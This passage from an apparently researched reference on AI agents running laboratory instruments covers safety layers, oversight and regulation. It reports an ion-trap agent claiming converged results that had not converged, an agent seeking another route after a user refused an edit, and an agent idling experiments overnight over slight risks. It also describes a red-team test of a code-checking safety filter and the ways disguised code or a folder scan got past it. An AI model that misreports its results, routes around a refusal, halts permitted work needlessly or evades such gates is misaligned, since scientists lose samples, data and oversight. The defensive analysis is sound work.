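The Argonne tests mostly measured whether an agent could complete a task, and did not compare it with the usual method. For the area scan at the nanoprobe, an experienced user would type one line of code. For focusing, the obvious comparison is a conventional search program that uses the same line widths. EAA's feature search was compared with human performance only informally, when the researchers remarked that a person could have finished sooner. The timed comparison at beamline 5.3.1 involved one user.

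*Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) cites a test by Kaiser and colleagues in which a language model tuned beam optics and competed with established optimisation methods. The same design would suit EAA's focusing task. Researchers could start EAA and an established optimiser from the same blurred positions and record the scans, time, failures and human interventions for each.

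A comparison should also include the time people spend preparing the agent, which involves describing the motors, writing the tools, setting the limits and correcting early mistakes. This preparation is worthwhile if many visitors use the agent, but may not be for an experiment that runs once.

### From one beamline to another

Even within Vriza's paper, a model's score on one instrument was a poor guide to its score on another. Without corrections, o3 scored 100% on the nanoprobe's easiest task but 0% on the robot's, because it invented commands that the robot did not have. GPT-4o did better with the robot, scoring 100% compared with 67% on the nanoprobe.

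The same software ran at both stations, so the general design carries over. But each station needed its own list of commands and its own corrections, because a lesson about grippers doesn't help with X-ray motors.

Beamlines that do similar work can differ in easily overlooked ways. At the nanoprobe, the number of points in a scan depends on whether a motor stops or moves continuously. At 2-ID-D, the beamline software displays images upside down compared with EAA's. The agent still found the cells because it used the numbers on the axes, but an agent that judged direction from the picture could have moved the wrong way.

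Memories could make this worse if an agent used them at another beamline. Advice such as "a positive value moves the beam up" may be wrong on another instrument. Each memory should therefore include the name of the instrument it came from, and staff should test it before an agent uses it elsewhere. At beamline 5.3.1, the developers adapted requests to different hardware, but only in simulation. Lightfall and VISION-CC have each reported sessions from only one beamline.

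The US Department of Energy plans to study this problem. The Vanguard USA's *DOE taps 4 national labs for $30M robotics testbeds* reports that the department selected four projects in October 2026. Argonne's will test whether robotic skills carry over between instruments and laboratories. Brookhaven's will use simulations designed to provoke failures and collect verified failures in an "atlas". It will judge both whether the robot completed its movements and whether the experiment produced a valid result. Only $2 million of the planned $30 million comes from the 2026 budget, and the rest depends on Congress.

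## What damage can an agent do, and what prevents it?

The failures that Brookhaven plans to collect in its atlas will vary greatly in severity. An agent can injure someone, damage the instrument, destroy a sample, or produce false data that look sound. Laboratories have strong protections against injury and much weaker ones against false data.

### Four kinds of harm

Radiation is the most serious risk of injury at a synchrotron. *The personnel protection system for a Synchrotron Radiation Accelerator Facility*, a review of the system at Stanford, describes very high radiation levels inside the shielding. Without safeguards, an agent could open a shutter while someone was in the hutch changing a sample. Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues list robots, special gases and cryogenic systems among the other hazards at Sirius, the Brazilian synchrotron.

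Equipment damage often starts with an ordinary movement. A microscope stage can hit a lens or a detector, and a probe tip can crash into the surface if the scan is too fast for the height feedback to follow. An unblocked X-ray or electron beam can overexpose a detector designed for much weaker signals. At beamlines, slits and other parts can overheat in the beam, according to Berkeley Lab.

The clearest example of how a sample can be lost comes from a neighbouring field. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Duke University that runs on Claude Opus 4.8. It writes programs to control a calcium ion and a molecular ion, which a radio-frequency field holds in a vacuum. A single command can turn off the field and release every ion, and the operator then has to reload the trap.

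The same experiment nearly produced false data. The agent was trying to extend the ion's coherence time (how long it keeps a quantum state). A magnetic field from the 60-hertz power lines made the signal collapse and then revive, but the agent fitted the data with a smooth bell-shaped decay, which cannot describe a revival. The human operator also noticed fitting errors that would have made the coherence time look longer than it was. Several times, the agent reported that its results had converged when they had not.

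When Wang and colleagues later asked the model about these problems separately, it answered correctly. They suspect that a long history of refining one method kept the agent from reconsidering it, though they base this on a single series of experiments. People notice a crashed tip almost at once, but they could miss a false coherence time and publish it.

### Protections from the bottom up

The lowest-level protection is a *hard stop*, a piece of metal that blocks a moving part. Many motorised stages also have a limit switch that stops the part shortly before it reaches the hard stop. Both protect one direction of movement at a time, so they may not prevent a collision between two parts that are each within their own range.

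The next layer is the set of motion limits in the motor controller or control system, which staff can tighten for a particular sample holder. In EPICS, programs can change a motor's software limits, so an agent with write access to them could widen the range and then make a move that the original limits would have blocked. Agents should have read-only access to these limits.

Equipment interlocks combine signals from several devices. They often run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeats a short, fixed program many times a second. *NSLS-II Beamline Equipment Protection System* describes a PLC that monitors and controls all the system's inputs and outputs, with EPICS above it for high-level monitoring and control. If a slit loses its cooling water, for example, a PLC can close a shutter upstream without waiting for EPICS.

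Berkeley Lab is piloting a tool, developed with the ESRF, that lets staff set up equipment interlocks without writing code. This should make temporary experiments easier to protect, but an agent running such an experiment should have no access to the tool.

Radiation and access interlocks protect people. Sirius runs them on a separate PLC from equipment protection. *Personnel safety system for the beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source* (Hawkins, Friedman and colleagues) describes two independent interlock chains at Argonne's synchrotron, so that one fault cannot remove the protection. The system is also *fail-safe*, meaning that a failure such as a power cut leaves it in a safe state. Typically, someone has to search the hutch and close its door before the beam can enter. Until then, an agent's command to open the shutter has no effect.

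Software checks form the top layer. They include the Northwestern schemas, the Queue Server's rules, the limits in an MHS driver and any control grant. These checks can be adapted to each experiment and can block commands that every lower layer would allow, but they are the easiest to bypass. Lightfall's developers state that their agent layer is not a safety system.

| Protection | A mistake it stops | A mistake that gets past it |
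|---|---|---|
| Hard stops and limit switches | Driving a stage past the end of its travel | Moving two parts into each other |
| Controller limits | Moving a stage 3 metres instead of 3 micrometres | Using `movr` instead of `mov` when both positions are in range |
| Equipment interlocks | Leaving the beam on a slit that has lost its cooling | Exposing a fragile sample for too long |
| Radiation and access interlocks | Opening the shutter while the hutch door is open | Crashing a tip |
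| Software checks | Tilting to 95° when the schema allows 80° | Scanning the wrong element over a valid range |

None of these protections would have detected the jammed positioner at Boston College, because a tip that fails to move does not exceed a limit.

The lower layers must not depend on the agent, because whatever caused its mistake could also disable the protection. A model that confuses tilt with rotation will probably miss the error when it checks its own command. An agent that has lost its connection to the cloud cannot send a stop command. Even a working agent may be too slow. If it takes 5 seconds to respond, a stage moving at 1 millimetre per second travels another 5 millimetres.

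Some laboratories do not rely on the control system for protection either. PPPL's *Equipment & Personnel Protection*, a page about a fusion experiment at Princeton, states that its EPICS control system is not designed to protect equipment or people. The system has no redundancy or fault tolerance. An agent that works through EPICS adds more ways to fail, which strengthens the case for separate interlocks.

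### A sample destroyed within every limit

Interlocks and range checks offer little protection to a fragile sample. Consider a frozen protein under an electron beam with a current of 50 picoamperes. The number of electrons that hit each unit of area is

dose = *I* × *t* / (*e* × *A*)

where *I* is the current, *t* the exposure time, *e* the charge of one electron and *A* the illuminated area. A current of 50 picoamperes is about 312 million electrons per second. If the beam covers a square 100 nanometres wide, the area is 1,000 × 1,000 ångströms, or a million square ångströms. Each square ångström therefore receives about 312 electrons per second.

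Microscopists usually limit the total dose on frozen proteins to a few tens of electrons per square ångström, and the finest details fade before that. If a protein tolerates 50 electrons per square ångström, a beam delivering 312 per second reaches that limit in about 0.16 seconds. The right limit depends on the protein, the beam energy and the detail the scientist needs, so the research team has to supply it.

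The Northwestern schemas allow exposures of up to 60 seconds, but here a one-second exposure would deliver more than six times the tolerable dose. The stage would not move, the vacuum would stay normal and no interlock would respond. The image might look sharp, because a high dose reduces noise, but it would show a damaged protein. A single valid command would therefore ruin the sample and produce false data.

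Shorter exposures help only if someone tracks the total dose. An exposure of 0.06 seconds delivers about 19 electrons per square ångström, so three of them exceed the limit. The dose also depends on the area the beam covers. Spread over a square 1 micrometre wide, the same beam delivers only about 3 electrons per square ångström per second, and the protein lasts 16 seconds. If an agent then magnifies the image tenfold without changing the current or the exposure time, the dose rises a hundredfold.

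Ordinary code can prevent overexposure with a dose budget. Before each exposure, the harness calculates the dose, adds it to the total for that part of the sample, and refuses the exposure if the total would exceed the limit. The total has to include the dose from focusing images and from any time the beam rests on the sample between images. The budget needs a margin for measurement error. If the microscope reports a current 20% below the true value, the real dose is 25% higher than the recorded one, so the budget should be 80% of the dose the sample can tolerate.

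### A gate for code written by a model

A dose budget is easy to enforce when the agent requests one exposure at a time. If the agent writes a whole program, the harness has to work out what the program will do before running it. Wang and colleagues built a gate that does this for their ion trap, although it checks hardware limits and not the effect on the ions.

The agent writes Python for ARTIQ, control software that times laser pulses and other signals to the nanosecond. Every tool call goes first to a separate program, the *safety filter*, which forwards it only if it has a valid token. An automatically issued token works once, and only for a call with the exact contents it was issued for, so the agent needs a new token if it changes the script.

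A script must pass two checks to get a token automatically. First, as in Osprey, static analysis rejects code that contains forbidden commands. The filter then runs the script on a simulator, which lists every hardware operation the script would perform. The filter compares the frequencies, amplitudes, voltages and pulses with limits that the operator has set for each device, and blocks the script if any value is outside them. If the simulator is unavailable, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

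This method checks a program's effects, so it can catch a loop that raises a voltage step by step past the limit. No language model is involved in the decision.

The team also kept two especially hazardous parts away from the agent. The filter blocks any script that operates the vacuum chamber's oxygen inlet valve or the valve's high-voltage line. The oven that supplies the atoms is better protected because it has no interface to the agent, so a bug in the filter cannot give the agent access to it.

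The simulator cannot predict what the experiment will measure. Its photon counter always returns zero, so if a script branches on whether an ion is dark or bright, the simulator tests only the dark case. A script with 20 such decisions has more than a million possible paths. The filter therefore rejects scripts when it detects that they depend on measurements taken during the run. The agent can still adapt by running one script, reading the result and writing another.

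This restriction would rule out some of the most useful programs that agents have written. For example, the actions of QuEra's laser-recovery program depend on what it measures, so a gate like this could not approve it automatically, and a person would have to.

### What the gate stopped and what got through

Wang and colleagues attacked their own filter on a second ion-trap system, at the University of Maryland. They used the live control hardware but no trapped ions. They submitted 1,932 scripts, written by a language model or by hand, and ran about 250 further tests on the filter's internal functions.

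The filter blocked every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, including values hidden in recorded pulse sequences. It also approved all 631 scripts that represented normal calibration work, which matters because staff may switch off a filter that keeps blocking legitimate experiments. If future scripts resemble these, the false rejection rate is probably below about 0.5%, but the researchers chose the scripts themselves, and real use may be more varied.

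Some unsafe scripts got through because the researchers had left certain protections to the operator. The filter cannot correct a limit that the operator set too high. It also stores approvals and reuses them for identical scripts, so if the operator tightens a limit, an old approval remains valid until someone cancels it by hand.

The filter also checks each script separately, so it could pass two scripts that together exceed a limit. For example, one script might leave a laser on at 60% of a beam's total permitted power, and the next might add a second laser at 60%. Repeated exposures of a frozen protein raise the same problem.

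The paper is inconsistent about devices that the operator has not listed. In its description of the design, the filter blocks them and prompts a person, but in its test results, the filter lets them through. Any laboratory that copies the design should test this case first.

Wang and colleagues also found three gaps that they intend to close or reduce:

- Disguised code can slip past the list of forbidden commands, for example by calling a function under another name.
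- The simulator does not reproduce every feature of the devices, so its list of operations can differ from what the hardware does.
- When the control software scans its folder of experiments, it can run a file the agent has just written before the filter has reviewed it.

The folder scan seems the most urgent problem, because an agent could trigger it without trying to evade anything. It also conflicts with the paper's claim that the agent has no way around the gate. The researchers left the gap open for efficiency.

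Disguised code should be easier to block. Every disguise that worked relied on calling a device indirectly, which none of the 631 normal scripts did. The team therefore plans to replace the list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. This will block more unsafe code, but also some legitimate code that uses an unfamiliar method.

This design requires an accurate simulator of each microscope or beamline, and the simulated electron microscope that Pattison's team built is not realistic enough. Even an accurate simulator would not have caught the wrong fit to the coherence data, because every hardware operation behind it was within limits.

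### Text that could misdirect an agent

Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes honest mistakes or reads misleading text, such as a malformed entry in an experiment log. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and does not always distinguish between them. Its next action could therefore be influenced by text in a sample name, file header, error message or scientific paper that the scientist never meant as an instruction.

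Shared facilities have a lot of text that could mislead an agent. At Berkeley, Claude read free-form notes that earlier users had left with their data, and Vriza's agents took film-making conditions from a paper. Most misleading text will probably be accidental, such as an old note recommending a voltage for a different sample. But someone who can write to a shared database could also add text to misdirect an agent.

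Telling the model to ignore instructions in data helps but is not reliable. A safer design ensures that nothing the agent reads can expand its permissions. An agent searching old notes needs no permission to move motors. When it later requests a movement, ordinary code can check the request against limits that neither the agent nor the notes can change. A misleading note could still lead the agent to choose a poor setting within those limits, so a person should confirm unusual settings taken from old notes.

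The descriptions in an MHS driver also need protection, because the agent relies on them to understand the equipment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) warns that a compromised agent, account or driver could expose equipment to unauthorised commands. It notes that Anthropic's announcement gave no details of authentication, network isolation or driver integrity checks. Anthropic plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners during the research preview and to publish guidance when it releases the standard.

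### US accelerator rules

The US Department of Energy (DOE) applies its accelerator rules to its laboratories through their contracts. The current rules are in the DOE order *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), approved on 5 August 2026. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has had the order in its contract since 18 August. A laboratory whose contract still contains the 2022 version must follow that version until the contract changes. The new order appeared during a wider DOE review that revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in Berkeley Lab's contract, according to Berkeley Lab (2026).

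The order covers DOE beamlines whether or not an agent runs them, though it does not mention AI. Its definition of an accelerator includes experimental apparatus that uses the beam, and its definition of operations includes installing samples. The laboratory must analyse the hazards and obtain DOE's approval for a *safety envelope*, the conditions and controls that keep operation safe. The envelope includes *credited controls*, such as interlocks and barriers, that are essential for protecting workers, the public or the environment. Staff must immediately stop any activity that violates the envelope.

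Laboratories must also review new activities that could introduce an unassessed accelerator hazard. An agent probably would not introduce one if it submitted the same plans as a visiting scientist and was subject to the same interlocks, but it probably would if it could change a credited control. If the approved envelope did not adequately cover the new hazard, the laboratory would need DOE's permission before going ahead.

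Commercial electron microscopes are exempt from these requirements, as are other accelerators with energies of up to 10 million electronvolts. Electron microscopes typically operate at 300,000 electronvolts or less. The order does not apply to scanning probe microscopes because they do not accelerate a beam of particles. At Berkeley Lab, an agent at an Advanced Light Source beamline comes under the full accelerator programme, but Claude on the TEAM 0.5 microscope probably does not.

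Exempt microscopes are still subject to federal radiation and worker-safety rules. In January 2026, DOE proposed removing several sections of the worker-safety rule, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026). The August accelerator order still relies on that rule to manage the hazards of some exempt equipment.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (the Machinery Regulation) applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with powered moving parts, which could include a laboratory robot or a motorised sample stage. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, so a test rig that a research group builds for one experiment would probably be exempt, but a commercial robot arm or a permanent beamline station might not be. A laboratory that builds a machine for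 its own use can count as the manufacturer.

The regulation sets requirements for machines when someone sells them or first puts them into service, so a laboratory does not have to recertify an old instrument just because an agent now controls it. It might have to if the agent creates a new hazard. If a robot arm used to move only while the room was empty and an agent now moves it near people, the laboratory may need new guards, and the change could then count as a *substantial modification* under the regulation.

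Several of the technical requirements suit agents well. Neither connecting a remote device nor losing a network connection may create a hazardous situation. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls, which is close to granting exclusive control that a person can always override. Machines designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space. These requirements mainly protect human health and safety, so they would not prevent an agent from overexposing a protein.

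Safety software can come under stricter rules. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that anyone who writes an MHS file with speed limits for a robot arm may have created a regulated safety component. This is possible if the supplier sells the software separately and intends it to protect people, but much less likely if a laboratory writes the file for itself or the limits protect only a sample.

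TNW also suggests that the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity may not be enough for such a file. But the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes mandatory outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in. A fixed speed limit uses no machine learning, and an agent that only chooses the next measurement performs no safety function as long as separate interlocks protect people. Laboratories therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep agents out of their safety systems.

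The regulation is less clear about an agent that does perform a safety function, because its definitions do not include "self-evolving". An agent can change its behaviour by storing new memories, as Vriza's agents did, while its language model stays the same.

In July 2026, the European Union moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write the detailed requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's general health and safety requirements will apply to machines that contain AI, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains.

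## When must a person approve, watch or take over?

An agent can destroy a frozen protein without tripping an interlock or breaking a machinery rule, so some decisions need a person. But people can judge only what the software shows them, and their attention fades. Asking them for approval more often may therefore make an experiment slower and less safe.

### Five forms of oversight

An approval gate can cover every state-changing call, a whole plan, or only actions above a threshold. A person can also watch the run and stop it if necessary, or review it afterwards.

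| Form | What the person sees and decides | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to every action | The next call and its parameters; may it run? | One clearly wrong command, such as a scan nobody requested | Harm that builds up over many calls |
| Consent to a whole plan | The goal, steps and limits; does the experiment make sense? | The wrong element, a missing step, too high a total dose | Faults that appear during the run |
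| Consent above a threshold | Only large or unusual actions; is this exception justified? | A move of 5 millimetres where 50 micrometres is normal | Many small actions, and dangerous ones that the rule counts as small |
| Watching with power to stop | Live images, positions and alarms; should the run continue? | Drift, a fading signal, a scan of the wrong area | Anything faster than the person's reaction |
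| Review afterwards | The data and the log; is the result reliable? | False results and repeated mistakes | It comes too late to save the sample |

Commercial agents mostly ask people to approve one command at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that these prompts give the least information, often just the command on one line.

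*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an approval prompt can mislead. A user wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the prompt doesn't show what the report contains.

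On an electron microscope, a request for one more short exposure can look harmless even if it takes a frozen protein past its dose limit, so the approval prompt should show the total dose so far. Lightfall's threshold for large moves would also need a running total.

A plan can show the totals before a scan starts. At beamline 5.3.1, for instance, the user can check the element, the energy range and the number of points. But the plan doesn't show faults that occur after it is approved, such as a motor jamming hours later.

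A person watching the run can catch that kind of fault if it develops slowly. But people need about a quarter of a second to react even to a signal they expect, which is too slow to interrupt one of the Boston College voltage pulses or to save the frozen protein from overexposure.

### Which actions need a person?

The right form of oversight depends on whether the laboratory can undo the action, how much it could lose, and whether a measurement can show that the action worked. All three depend on the situation as well as the command. Moving a stage back normally undoes a move, but not if the stage has hit a lens. Almost nothing is lost if an exposure damages a test sample, but damaging the only good crystal could waste months of work. Focusing is easy to leave to an agent because the next image shows whether it worked.

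*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. Instrument software could show this too, if the laboratory supplies the necessary information about the sample.

The following table is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. It assumes that interlocks and range checks are already in place.

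| Action | Can the laboratory undo it? | What is at risk | Can a measurement check the result? | Suggested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a temperature | Nothing to undo | Almost nothing | Yes, with a second sensor | None; keep a log |
| Refocus on a durable sample | Yes | A few minutes | Yes, from image sharpness | Review afterwards |
| Move a stage in an area known to be clear | Yes | A few minutes | Yes, from readbacks and images | Consent above a set total distance |
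| Move a stage close to a lens or detector | Not after a collision | The instrument | Only partly before contact | Consent to each approach, with a person watching |
| Scan a durable sample overnight | Lost time is gone | Hours of beamtime | Mostly, from the detector signal | Consent to the plan, with alarms |
| Image a frozen protein | No | The sample | Dose yes; damage only afterwards | Consent to the plan, with a dose budget |
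| Heat a sample through a phase change | Often not | The sample and all later measurements | Yes, but only after the change | Consent to the plan, with a maximum temperature |
| Pulse a tip | No | The tip and a patch of surface | Yes, with a new image | Consent to a voltage range, an area and a number of pulses |
| Reset a motor's zero | Only if the old value is on record | Every saved position | Yes, with a reference object | Consent each time, with the evidence shown |
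| Change a safety interlock | Perhaps not before someone is hurt | People | Only through a formal test | No agent access; authorised staff only |

An irreversible action, such as pulsing a tip, does not always need its own approval prompt. At Boston College, two identical pulses had opposite effects, and an operator asked to approve them could not have predicted which would help. The operator can judge whether the tip is expendable and whether the chosen patch of surface matters. If a laboratory has only one suitable tip, the operator should decide on each pulse separately.

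Operators can also reasonably relax oversight as they gain experience with an agent. During Quailbot's apprenticeship, the agent first needed permission to act, and the operator later let it work more independently. This independence should be limited to the procedures and the kind of sample the agent has practised on.

### 480 prompts or 20 plans

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent makes 40 state-changing calls an hour for 12 hours. If every call needs approval, someone has to answer 480 prompts, one every 90 seconds. Grouping the calls into plans of about 24 would reduce this to about 20 approvals.

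In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds to answer one that summarised the combined consequences of the agent's actions. At those speeds, 480 prompts would take roughly 2 hours 10 minutes or 4 hours 25 minutes. A plan takes longer to read, but 20 plans at 5 minutes each would take 1 hour 40 minutes. The scientist could also approve several plans in the evening and then sleep, which is impossible with a prompt every 90 seconds.

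The extra reading time was worthwhile in the experiment. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with the summary. A third group saw the same facts in a chronological log and approved 32.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional information, and the difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance.

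Even with the best display, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Unsafe requests should be much rarer at a beamline, so people there would probably be less alert to them.

### How attention fades

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. People who watch for rare signals also start to miss more of them, often within half an hour, even when they are trying hard. This is called the *vigilance decrement*. Better displays do not always help. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

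The best measurements of how people respond to approval prompts come from coding agents, because their users see many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

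In the hypothetical 12-hour run, the fiftieth prompt would arrive after 75 minutes. If the testers' rates applied and a dangerous call were equally likely at any time, the person would have about a 6% chance of catching it. A scientist with an irreplaceable sample would probably do better than testers working on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an alternative to these prompts. But the decline during a session fits what psychologists have found in other monitoring tasks.

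In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans. However, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

Many users stop answering approval prompts. According to The Decoder, new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A prompt to run a beamline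 plan by name has the same weakness if it does not show what the plan will do.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how a tiring reviewer affects an agent's safety. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 39% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 22% when it sent only the riskiest 72% of actions.

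At 40 requests an hour, Turan's simulated reviewer would reach the minimum after 90 requests, or 2 hours 15 minutes. The simulation assumes how people tire instead of measuring it, so these percentages are not predictions for a laboratory. It does show that an unnecessary prompt can do harm by tiring the reviewer, even if the reviewer answers it correctly.

Requiring a person to approve every action can work comparatively well over short periods. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

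Another group first wrote standing rules for broad categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they usually approved the action when prompted. A laboratory that wants fewer prompts therefore needs rules that allow or block actions automatically, such as a maximum dose, and should use "ask" only where a person has something to add.

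Software can also do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did not get worse during long sessions. But the test covered only coding, where deleting a database is recognisably harmful. Whether a microscope command does harm may depend on the sample's earlier exposure. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

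This classifier became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Argonne's BAIT server relies on the harness to approve instrument commands, so a laboratory that connects the server to Claude Code should set its own approval rules instead of relying on the default.

### What the facilities recommend

In January 2026, 100 people from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones met at Berkeley Lab to discuss agents. *Agentic AI for User Facilities*, a report on the meeting in *Synchrotron Radiation News* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), describes a consensus on the "co-pilot" model, in which agents recommend actions and people approve those with important consequences. By default, an agent can only read, and any change to the instrument needs a person's consent.

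The participants wanted agents to propose and validate a complete plan before acting on shared equipment, and to keep planning strictly separate from execution. Simulations should test the plan before it reaches an instrument. An agent should have only some of the rights of the person it works for, and only during that person's beamtime. The participants also recommended isolated software environments and adversarial testing combined with experimental checks.

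The report raises two problems that approval gates do not solve. Visitors with little training may be alone with an agent at night, when there may be no expert to ask. Staff may also lose the ability to run the instrument by hand, which the report calls the most critical structural risk.

It also argues that facilities will adopt agents only for gains of around tenfold, because small improvements do not justify the disruption. One of its examples is a mirror adjustment at Diamond Light Source, which a Bayesian optimiser cut from a day to about 10 minutes. This is evidence for automation in general, not for language models. Requiring consent for every change would make a tenfold gain harder to achieve, which is another reason to approve plans instead of single steps.

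Du and colleagues published more specific recommendations from Argonne in September 2026. They describe an agent as a "fallible operator" whose limits should be enforced by software or hardware that does not depend on the model. The agent should have exclusive control while it acts, but an operator must be able to override it immediately. The software should also limit how fast the agent can send commands. This would give a person more time to notice a run of bad commands, but it would not help them stop a single fast one.

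The harness should ask for confirmation before consequential or irreversible actions, including those that change data on the host computer. Each approval should cover one target and one proposed change, under stated conditions, and the software should check that it still applies before acting. For example, changing the sample should void an earlier approval of a heating plan. An agent should not act on permission it remembers from an earlier session.

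Du and colleagues also say that if the preferred language model becomes unavailable and the harness switches to another, the switch should be visible to the user or require approval. At Boston College, Claude Opus 5 coped with the jammed positioner, but GPT-5.4 mini failed with the same instructions, so approval for a run with one model should not automatically cover a run with another.

For facility-wide systems, Du and colleagues recommend giving agents read-only access first, then letting them propose changes for review, and only later letting them carry out selected procedures. AutoPILOT, an assistant in development for several Argonne beamlines, matches the second stage. It looks up devices and drafts a plan, which the user reviews before it enters the queue. Throughout, scientists keep authority over the experiment's goals, unexpected results and their interpretation.

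The Berkeley and Argonne recommendations agree closely. Both draw on people who run such facilities, but they rest on experience and discussion rather than trials comparing forms of oversight. Neither lists exactly which instrument actions count as consequential, so each beamline still has to decide.

### Can an agent run overnight?

*ILLUMINE, Agents, and the Path to Closed-Loop Control at LCLS* (Poitevin, 2026) reports that delivering a stable beam at SLAC's X-ray laser still depends on skilled operators, and that manual setup is becoming harder to sustain as the facility is upgraded. Automation would help, but an overnight agent saves little work if a scientist has to stay awake to answer its prompts. At QuEra, some experiments sat idle all night because Claude had stopped to ask about a slight risk. The Delhi team left approval out of its atomic force microscope agent to avoid this problem.

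The case for supervision is that agents still miss the causes of problems when they cannot observe those causes. Quailbot's agents noticed a problem when a tip was bent and when a positioner jammed, but diagnosed neither fault. Cheng and colleagues found that people were needed mainly in such unexpected conditions, partly because people could look at the equipment or adjust it by hand.

More approval prompts would probably not have solved these problems. An operator who was asked to approve a move of 2,000 steps, and had no other evidence, would have had no reason to refuse. The operator helped because they knew the hardware and judged the images independently. Similarly, Luthra and colleagues describe a VISION-CC session in which the scientist noticed from a plot that a setting the agent had confirmed was having no effect.

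It therefore makes sense to let an agent work overnight within a plan that a person has approved, if the worst likely outcome is lost time. The agent should have to stop when it is uncertain, and also when measurements meet set conditions, such as a detector signal that suddenly halves, an image that has not changed after a long move, or a dose budget that has run out. The software can then put the instrument in a safe state and call someone. While waiting, the agent can analyse data or start another measurement that the plan allows.

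Some faults will trigger none of these conditions, so the plan should also limit the damage a fault can do. For example, if a team with ten similar samples lets the agent use two before a person checks the results, an unnoticed fault could ruin those two but not the other eight. If a sample is irreplaceable, the team should do the irreversible steps while an expert is present and leave the agent to analyse the data overnight.

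When a user refuses an action, the software should block every route to it, so that the refusal holds even when nobody is watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request, as Lightfall's agent did when it could not edit a panel.

### Stopping and taking over

Stopping an instrument suddenly can do more damage than letting it finish. For example, an X-ray scan might spend 0.01 seconds on each point. If someone stops the motors but leaves the shutter open for a minute, one point receives 6,000 times its planned exposure.

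According to NSLS-II, Bluesky's `abort` and `stop` commands both perform cleanup before ending a paused plan, whereas `halt` is an emergency stop that skips cleanup. The RunEngine also stops every motor it has used before it returns control to the user. However, cleanup closes the shutter only if the code for the plan or its devices includes that step, so staff should test this for each plan.

These commands also leave different records. `abort` marks the run as aborted, but `stop` marks it as a success. Someone who uses `stop` on a bad scan should add a note, or an agent may later treat the data as good. BCDA-APS warns that `halt` writes no closing document.

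A plan without a checkpoint will abort instead of pausing, according to NSLS-II's documentation for *bluesky.run_engine.RunEngine.request_pause*. A plan that does pause may leave the beam on the sample unless its author has arranged for the shutter to close.

A safe stop therefore has several parts:

1. Remove whatever is causing harm. This means closing the shutter at a beamline, deflecting the beam in an electron microscope, or ending the voltage pulse on a scanning probe.
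2. Block further state-changing calls from the agent and stop the queue, so that another plan does not begin.
3. Bring moving parts to rest, unless it is safer to let them finish. A robot that stops while carrying a frozen sample may let it thaw.
4. Keep protective systems running. These include cooling and vacuum pumps, and the feedback that holds an STM tip above the surface until the tip has withdrawn.
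5. Read back the shutter, positions and voltages, and report that the instrument has stopped only when they confirm it.

Du and colleagues recommend this last check for any cancelled operation. If a person is in danger, the emergency stop has to act at once, whatever happens to the sample, and its signal should go straight to the hardware.

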